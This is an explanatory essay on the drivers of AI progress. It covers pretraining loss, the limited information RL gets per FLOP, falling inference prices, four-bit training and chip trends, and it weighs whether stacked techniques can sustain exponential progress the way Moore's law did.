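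Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵, a case its disclosure strengthens. But the claim is more credible because McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the figure helps competitors, and he expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

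### Compute, data and methods changed together

Neither company published the training compute for each point on its curve. The models also differ in size, training data and design, so the losses alone can't show why they fell.

If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew 5× a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the total increase would be 56-fold over two and a half years. The following table compares this increase with the gains in effective compute calculated above.

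| Assumed floor | Gain in effective compute | Part left for better methods and data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18× | none |
| 0.6 | 69× | 1.2× |
| 0.7 | about 3,100× | 56× |

If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI's models improved less than they should have from the extra compute alone. If it is 0.6, growth in compute could explain almost the whole fall. If it is 0.7, better methods and data contributed as much as compute. If OpenAI's compute grew more slowly than the trend, methods and data must have contributed more in every case.

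The sudden start of the fall also doesn't show whether more compute or better methods caused it. OpenAI may have kept its pretraining runs small while it expanded RL, as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 suggests, then trained much larger models when new data centres opened. In that case, the loss would have stayed flat and then dropped sharply even if OpenAI's methods had improved at a steady rate. The same curve could come from several research ideas reaching production together in early 2026, with little growth in compute.

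If Claude 3.7 Sonnet used at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, any later Anthropic model under the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP used at most five times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.15, a fivefold increase would remove about 21% of the reducible loss. The total loss fell 15%, from 0.279 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, which is 21% of the reducible loss if the floor is about 0.08 and more if the floor is higher. With a higher floor, better methods and data must have produced some of Anthropic's gain, provided that Fable 5.2 is under the limit, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

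## Gains from reinforcement learning, inference and hardware

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer answers account for most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That progress could slow once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, unless better methods, cheaper inference or better chips compensate.

### Why RL learns little from a long attempt

A model gets a correction for every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single grade. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a math problem, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. That grade carries at most one bit of information. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of text with a loss of 0.8, each token carries 0.8/ln 2, or about 1.15 bits, for a total of about 11,500 bits.

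The RL attempt also takes more compute, at eight FLOP per parameter per token (two to write it and six to learn from it) compared with six for pretraining. Pretraining therefore gets about 15,000 times as much information from each FLOP. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), similarly estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The bits aren't equally useful, though, because much of the information in web text is trivia, while the grade depends directly on whether the solution worked.

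Many attempts yield even less than one bit. In a common form of RL, the model tries each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If they all get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases. RL therefore works best when the base model already succeeds fairly often.

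### Ord's estimates

Ord estimated the returns to RL from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, as RL compute and inference compute each grow about 100-fold. The extra inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the extra RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

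Earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. Each new GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain, so Ord concludes that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute.

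RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. The table extends one of Ord's examples, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total for ten times the RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute across the industry before cheap gains ended. His November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

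The best support for Ord's slope is OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 during training, in which the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. His comparison with GPT-5 is weaker evidence because it assumes GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, a figure OpenAI hasn't published.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a few points on one company's charts are weak evidence, and that RL methods have probably improved since o3. It cites experiments in which a better RL recipe had more than twice the slope of a common one. If OpenAI's slope had doubled since o1, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. But the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show only that the slope can change.

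### RL curves that level off

Those experiments come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team then measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted this curve to the results:

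R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In one set of runs, the best recipe had a B of about 2, which gives these returns:

| RL compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 80% |
| 4 × C_mid | 94% |
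| 8 × C_mid | 98% |

The first doubling after the midpoint adds 30% of the possible gain, and the third adds only 4%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the score up to 100,000.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it, though they slowed early progress. Other changes, such as a setup that left chips idle for less time, mainly helped the model approach the ceiling sooner. These gains overlap. Once the team had combined all its best choices, undoing the change in arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

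This ceiling applies to one model trained repeatedly on the same problems, so it doesn't show what new or harder problems would add. It is also hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve with a ceiling and one without both fitted its data almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. A laboratory could therefore be close to a ceiling while its scores are still rising steadily.

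### Better base models gain more from RL

Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, which outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. This suggests that better pretraining makes RL more productive, although the two models differed in more than size.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the connection more directly with chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and got a reward only if every move was right. The team compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

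Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and this relationship was almost perfectly consistent at the highest RL budgets. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

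If this holds for frontier models, slower progress in pretraining would also reduce the returns to RL. Even so, pretraining should not always get the largest share of new compute. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A laboratory that shifts compute towards RL may simply be following the best split for a larger budget.

Pretraining and RL also improved different things. RL made the chess models more likely to solve a puzzle on a single try. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, while more pretraining often raised it. On hard puzzles, RL increased the probability of some correct moves that had been unlikely before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

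These experiments were tiny by frontier standards. The chess models used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for pretraining, over a million times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The experiments are good evidence that the two stages can reinforce each other, but they can't show how large this effect is in a model like Claude.

### Cheaper answers and longer answers

The price of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a harder question takes 100 times as many tokens, the answer costs ten times as much.

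In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for both effects. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

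| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32× |

The paper summarises this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in prices each year. For software engineering, the interval is wide enough to include no fall at all.

Lower prices can come from better methods, cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep prices near cost. Prices for these models fell about 4.6× a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. Dividing by an estimated hardware gain of 1.43× leaves about 3× a year for algorithmic progress in inference.

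The 3× figure covers only the models that offered the best value. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation gives a fall of 1.9× a year on AIME and no measurable fall on GPQA-Diamond. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of the 3× comes from distilling larger models into smaller ones. If so, the gain depends on large models continuing to improve, and forecasters can't treat it as independent of progress in training.

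Meanwhile, the best models became more expensive to run. The price of getting the record score on each benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher prices, but much less of it did on the other two benchmarks.

### Does the inference burden persist?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about what this means for the economics of AI. Ord argues that RL improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer reasoning. In one example, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as the ordinary model it was probably based on, and most of its advantage depended on the extra tokens. A laboratory pays for training once, but it or its customers pay for the extra tokens with every use. In Ord's view, inference is the main kind of compute scaling left, and it mostly gives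 models more time rather than making them more intelligent.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need long outputs, but doubts that these tasks stay expensive. It cites FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, on which scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall 5× to 10× a year. At those rates, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about one and a half to two years.

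Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but can be less reliable elsewhere, and that very small models may never be good at long, varied tasks.

Higher spending can also mean that models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. A model uses more tokens to write a whole program than to fix a single line, just as a programmer would take longer. The essay argues that unsustainable growth in inference probably doesn't explain most recent progress.

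Ord's argument applies best to people who always want the newest abilities, and Epoch AI's to those who can wait. Each new level of capability is expensive at first and then quickly gets cheaper, while the most advanced users move on to the next one. A shortage of chips could widen the gap between these two groups. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of frontier models while everyday users switch to smaller ones. Laboratories that use their best models for research would face the higher price.

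### Chips and four-bit training

Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average therefore depends heavily on one new generation of chips, and the rate over the next few years could be quite different.

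Chips can also do more work if they use less precise numbers. Many models train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses four bits, which can represent zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To cover a wider range, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, and the whole table of numbers shares another.

For example, if the largest number in a block is 0.12, a scale factor of 0.02 lets the chip store it as 6. The number 0.05 becomes 2.5, which the chip rounds to 2 or 3, and 0.004 becomes 0.2, which normally rounds to zero. Losing many small corrections to the model this way would bias training, so the chip rounds at random when calculating corrections. It turns 0.2 into 0.5 in 40% of cases and into zero in the rest, which keeps the average at 0.2.

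*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, reports on a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit numbers. Its final loss was slightly more than 1.5% higher than that of the same model trained with 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit model scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam (62.58% versus 62.62%), but did somewhat worse at coding.

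In a separate guide, Nvidia reports that NVFP4 training ran 1.31 to 1.73 times as fast as 8-bit training on the same chips. The newer of the two chips tested can do 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, but training as a whole speeds up less, as Amdahl's law predicts, because other parts of it don't get faster.

Even a small rise in loss can cancel this gain. For a model of that size and training length, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. A 1.5% increase is about 0.03, and removing it with a larger training run would take roughly twice the compute. But the similar benchmark scores suggest that the practical damage is smaller. Nvidia also found that switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training reduces the increase in loss.

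Newer methods also help. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and other Nvidia and academic researchers trained two models mostly in four bits, on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of each network in 16 bits. The models' final losses were less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of 16-bit training. When the team used four bits in every layer, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests could lead a laboratory to choose the wrong one.

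Software can speed up training without new chips, but part of the gain often comes from fixing software that was slow to begin with. In an announcement of a training record, NVIDIA says its JAX software became nearly ten times as fast in six months on one large model. It still reached only 1,025 trillion operations per second per chip, while another NVIDIA program, which had become 1.5 times as fast in the same length of time, reached 1,648 trillion. These are NVIDIA's figures for its own products.

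Byrnes's warning about double counting in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies here too. When a company adapts its training software to chips that support lower-precision numbers, the saving can be counted as a hardware gain or an algorithmic one, but not both.

### How one gain can lead to another

Cheaper inference could improve the next model by letting a laboratory run more RL attempts and generate more text for pretraining. A better base model would then gain more from RL, and the laboratory could distil the result into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

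The effect depends on how much of its possible gain from RL the model has already made. Suppose generating attempts takes 80% of a laboratory's RL budget and becomes three times as efficient. The same budget then covers 2.1 times as many attempts. On Khatri and colleagues' curve with a B of 2, a model at the midpoint would go from 50% to 82% of its possible gain, while a model already at 94% would reach only about 99%. The laboratory would then need harder problems, a better recipe or a better base model to benefit much from further efficiency gains.

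*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that as the compute available for generating attempts grows, the best number of attempts per problem rises and then levels off.

The laboratory may also see no savings in its RL budget. Gundlach and colleagues measured a rise in the cost of running frontier models, and they argue that the cost of RL plausibly follows it, because RL requires huge numbers of answers to increasingly complex tasks. Cheaper tokens would then help pay for longer attempts rather than more attempts.

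| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A given ability becomes cheaper to use | Measured on benchmarks by Gundlach and colleagues, using prices rather than laboratories' own costs |
| Cheaper inference leads to more RL attempts | Argued only; longer attempts may use up the savings |
| More RL improves the model | Measured by Khatri and colleagues, with returns that level off |
| Cheaper inference leads to more synthetic text | Argued only; follows if the laboratory spends the savings on it |
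| Synthetic text improves the base model | Measured in small experiments |
| A better base model gains more from RL | Measured by Shen and colleagues in chess and one small mathematics model |
| Better large models make small ones cheaper for a given ability | Distillation works, but its share of the fall in prices is only argued |

The measured links come from different models, tasks and scales, so multiplying their gains wouldn't give a reliable estimate for the whole chain. A direct test would start two laboratories with the same models and budgets but different inference costs, then compare the models they produced after several generations.

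## The comparison with Moore's law

Nobody has measured how gains in one stage of AI development carry over to the next through a whole generation of models. Some people think forecasters don't need such measurements, because computer chips improved fairly steadily for half a century while engineers replaced one technique after another. They expect that pretraining, RL and longer reasoning will each level off, but that new techniques will start before the old ones end, so overall progress will stay exponential at a steady rate.

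Each technique follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then fast progress, then very little. Suppose every technique adds 1, 3, 3 and 1 points to a capability score over four years, and a new one starts every two years. From the third year on, the total rises by 4 points a year, although no single technique improves steadily. But if one technique starts a year late, the total rises by only 3 points in the year it was due and 2 the next.

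The argument doesn't depend on knowing what the next technique will be. Specialists may predict a slowdown too early because they can see the limits of the methods they use but can't foresee methods that nobody has invented yet.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes, "We've ridden multiple exponentials," citing the huge models of 2023 and the reasoning models that followed. He expects the next big step to come from polishing the whole process of building AI. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he writes of training and inference efficiency that "this entire stack will compound". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, says of pretraining loss, "With clever ideas, we can make this number smaller."

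Lambert supports only part of the argument. He thinks the easy efficiency gains will take just a few years to capture, and that further gains will come more slowly, from designing chips and models together. He also expects AI progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and he doubts that AI-assisted tuning will produce the next fundamentally new method.

### What happened in chips

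Gordon Moore made his first forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year, and expected this to continue until 1975, when a chip would have 65,000 components. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* also gives a doubling time of one year. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* gives two years, which comes from Moore's later revision.

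In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore divided the gains into larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. He thought engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from layout, and predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. So Moore's law, the standard example of a steady trend, slowed early on, when one source of improvement ran out.

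For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 30%, it takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 1.4 times as fast. A chip can then hold twice as many transistors, all of them faster, without using more power. This is called Dennard scaling.

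Dennard scaling, the trend of transistors using less power as they shrank, ended in the mid-2000s because engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off. If the voltage stays the same, twice as many smaller transistors running 1.4 times as fast use about twice the power, and the chip overheats. Clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk.

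Chipmakers turned to other techniques, such as putting several processors on one chip instead of making a single processor faster. Intel introduced a new insulating material in 2007 and fin-shaped transistors a few years later, both of which reduced leakage. Around 2019, manufacturers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print finer patterns. More recently, they have moved power wiring to the back of the chip and joined several chips in one package.

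These techniques arrived on time partly because the chip industry planned for them. A smaller transistor is of little use until suppliers have the right lithography machines, chemicals and testing equipment. From 1992, the American chip industry published a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It set out the requirements for each coming generation of chips, up to 15 years ahead, and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to meet. Companies could then work on the same problems and have their parts ready at about the same time.

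AI labs share chip suppliers but keep many of their methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish explaining why Anthropic had details of its faster progress removed from an outside report. One reason was that the details could show others how to go faster.

### Which chip trends lasted

Whether Moore's law held depends on the measure.

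| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years for decades, with signs of slowing since about 2020 |
| Clock speed | Flat since 2004 |
| Cost per transistor | Stopped falling in 2011 and later rose |
| Density of SRAM, the memory inside processors | Same cell size in TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its improved 3-nanometre process |
| Density of DRAM, a computer's main memory | Now doubles about once a decade |

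Moore's original statement was about the cheapest way to make a component, so by his criterion the trend stopped in 2011. The memory figures come from *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, which checks chip forecasts made in 2021. Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, promise gains of just under 20% in SRAM density from their next processes, a small improvement after such a long gap.

The industry roadmap has also pushed back its expected date for wiring with an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) from 2028 to 2033. The same retrospective leaves open whether this is a plateau or a sign that better packaging has made finer wiring less urgent. Kressel is more optimistic, arguing in *The end of Moore's Law?* that fears of stagnation in computing power are premature, even though transistors are approaching physical limits.

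AI chips support Kressel's argument, because specialised circuits improved their performance so quickly that the retrospective couldn't isolate the effect of smaller transistors. But the retrospective also acknowledges overestimating the value of having many possible successors to a technology. Several new kinds of memory looked promising around 2021, but there has been little news of most of them since. Having many candidates doesn't guarantee that any will succeed, especially if they all face similar manufacturing problems.

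### The cost of keeping up with Moore's law

The trend looks less automatic when we count the research effort behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how many researchers it took to keep chip density growing about 35% a year (a doubling every two years). They added up research spending by chip companies and equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers.

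The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7% a year. If progress is proportional to research effort, applying 1971's effort to 2014's chips would have increased density by only about 2% a year, doubling it in around 36 years.

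The estimate depends on which spending counts. Some of the companies' research went into making chips more useful rather than denser, and universities did some of the research that helped make them denser. Correcting for both could change the factor of 18, but probably not the conclusion that the industry needed a large increase in effort. The researcher count also leaves out chip factories, which became far more expensive.

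Steady past progress in AI therefore doesn't show that progress would continue if inputs stopped growing. The chip industry could pay for more researchers because its sales kept growing. An AI laboratory might use AI systems to do some of the work of additional researchers, but those systems need compute too.

### Why linked parts improve more slowly

*Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) offers one explanation for why progress gets harder. Its model treats a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. An engineer picks a part at random and redesigns it, which forces changes to the parts linked to it. Each changed part gets a new, random cost. The engineer keeps the new design only if it lowers the total cost of the changed parts.

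Suppose each part currently costs 0.1, and a redesigned part's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parts are independent, a random redesign of one part has a 0.1 chance of lowering its cost. If two parts have to change together, their new costs must total less than 0.2, and the chance of that is 0.2²/2, or 0.02. The chance is lower because an engineer can no longer keep a good change to one part and discard a bad change to the other.

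| Parts that change together | Chance of improvement when each costs 0.1 | When each costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 222,000 |

As the technology gets better, linked parts become much harder to improve than independent ones. McNerney and colleagues show that after many attempts, *t*, cost falls roughly as

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

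where *d* is the number of parts that change together and γ measures how hard it is to find a good design for a single part. In this example, γ is 1. Halving the cost then takes twice as many total attempts if the parts are independent, four times as many if they are in pairs, and eight times as many if they are in threes.

In real technologies, some parts are linked to many other parts and some to only a few. In the model, the parts that are hardest to improve then set the long-run rate of progress. Progress can also become uneven, with long periods of little change before someone improves a bottleneck.

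The formula describes progress per attempt, so cost falls exponentially over time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. If total attempts double every year, the cost of a technology with independent parts halves every year, while the cost of one with parts linked in pairs halves every two years. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that a steady trend in chips required growing research effort. However, the model leaves out skill and treats invention as random search.

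AI systems have linked parts. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations suggest that the components of a modern transformer are suited to each other, and a new base model needs its own post-training. But a laboratory can often improve data filters, chips and inference software separately, so *d* varies across AI development, and nobody has estimated it.

### Experience curves in other technologies

Many other technologies have become cheaper at a fairly regular rate. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. Such a relation between cost and total production is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. Under Moore's law, generalised to other products, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year.

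In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They fitted each formula to the earlier part of a technology's history, used it to predict later costs, and compared the predictions with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind.

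Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs almost equally well because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Suppose costs fall 20% with every doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years. Costs then fall 10.6% a year, so both laws fit. If growth in total production slows to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall only 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

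The same problem arises in AI, where compute has risen steadily over time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Nagy and colleagues' results are good evidence that technological progress is often predictable while investment and production keep growing, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when that growth slows. Another limitation is that their test was about cost. A steady fall in the cost of an existing product is closer to catch-up progress than to a rise in the best available capability.

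### The capability trend as a test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a reasonable way to test the comparison, because it covers models built with several different techniques. A straight line in ECI can correspond to exponential growth in effective compute, because each tenfold increase adds the same number of points in the *Rosetta Stone* model behind the index.

On Epoch AI's figures, the top score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That adds up to about 30 points by November 2026, compared with about 13 for models that don't reason at length. Reasoning therefore sped up progress, rather than just replacing an older technique at the same pace.

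Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested more formally for a change of rate. It fitted several kinds of curve to progress since 2023 and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up compared with a single straight line on three of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's task lengths, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions across those three.

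AI therefore hasn't followed one constant exponential. Someone who extended the earlier ECI line in 2024 would have underestimated later progress. The data fits a weaker version of the stacked S-curve argument, in which new techniques have so far arrived before progress stalled. OpenAI kept making progress through RL and longer reasoning while its pretraining loss stayed flat, and the top ECI score kept rising at about the same rate after pretraining picked up again in 2026.

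The AI record covers only one or two changes of technique over about three years, while the record for chips covers decades. The rate could also be changing again. ETV Bharat reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Some forecasters use the age of a trend to estimate how much longer it will last. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests this for people who know nothing about a trend's causes. Under this rule, a trend has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has, and a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. Alexander gets seven years by dating the current era of AI from 2019.

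But his rule applies to the time since the trend last changed shape, which for ECI was September 2024. A trend just over two years old has about a 48% chance of changing within the next two years. The change could be in either direction, and the last one was upwards. Forecasters also know something about the causes, such as plans for new data centres, so they shouldn't rely on the rule alone.

### Units, forgotten trends and a shared input

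Critics object that ECI, unlike a transistor count, has no physical unit. One reply is that the index still has a statistical meaning, because each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount. Fourteen points multiply the odds by about 17 on ARC-AGI but only by about 3 on WeirdML. The size of a year's progress therefore depends heavily on the task, even if ECI rises in a straight line.

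Measures with clearer units don't solve the problem. Pretraining loss has an exact definition, yet Cotra and Denain needed two lines with very different slopes to fit OpenAI's figures. METR's measure is in hours of human work, but success on test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from ECI scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

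Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat the index as a direct measure of practical usefulness. Transistor counts had a similar weakness, since they kept rising after 2004 while single-core processor speed improved much more slowly. But the comparison doesn't show that the index ranks models in the wrong order or misdates the 2024 acceleration.

A second objection is that people remember Moore's law because it lasted. The airspeed record also rose through several generations of technology, from propellers to jets. According to Astral Codex Ten, it stopped at about 3,500 km/h, partly because nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next kind of engine. Nagy and colleagues' sample reduces the bias toward trends that lasted but can't remove it, because technologies that failed early rarely leave long records of cost and production.

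Alexander replies with cases where forecasters predicted a plateau too soon. Official projections repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off, and in early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a curve that levels off to METR's task lengths, shortly before a new model far exceeded it. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they have the same bias in the opposite direction. They show that it is hard to tell when an S-curve will bend, but they don't show how often trends continue.

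The gaps between new methods are also irregular. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances about constant. But its list of landmarks goes from multilayer neural networks in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, then to transformers in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. These gaps range from two years to 43. Recent advances may also seem more important now than they will in a few decades, which would make the latest gaps seem too short.

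If compute growth slows, the most serious objection to the comparison is that AI's techniques may all slow together, because pretraining, RL, synthetic data and research experiments all need compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few methods whose benefits grow with training compute, so algorithmic progress could slow as well.

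Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms matter but thinks their effect on companies' own estimates is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. If a company compares its new recipe with last quarter's at the same scale, a method used in both recipes gives neither an advantage, so its growing benefit doesn't inflate the estimate. Davidson has no data on how companies measure progress, and he calls on them to publish it.

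His reply addresses a measurement problem, but not the compute that researchers need to find the next method. The history of chips doesn't settle that question either, because the chip industry also depended on shared inputs, mainly money and skilled researchers, and kept increasing both. New techniques sustained Moore's law while those inputs grew, so AI would face a harder test if growth in its main input, compute, slowed.

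## Whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute

Researchers find better methods by thinking of ideas and testing them, and the tests take compute. If compute grows more slowly, a laboratory could hire more people or have AI systems do more of the research. Whether that would keep new methods coming depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose compute growth falls from 5× to 2× a year. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, overall progress falls to 66% of its former rate. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to 1.6× a year, and overall progress falls to 43% of its former rate. Slower compute growth would also reduce the gains from methods whose advantage grows with scale, even if a laboratory kept finding new ideas.

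### The research production function

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from the inputs to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Quality of the laboratory's algorithms, as a multiplier on its compute |
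| dA/dt | How fast A improves |
| K | Compute used for research |
| L | Research labour, whether by people or by AI systems |
| F | The research effort that K and L produce together |
| φ | Below 1 if proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve, above 1 if they get easier |
| λ | 1 if doubling the effort doubles the progress, lower if parallel work is less productive |
| θ | A constant that sets the scale |

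If φ is 0.5 and λ is 1, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as good needs twice the research effort to keep improving them by the same percentage each year. The chip industry needed more and more researchers for a similar reason.

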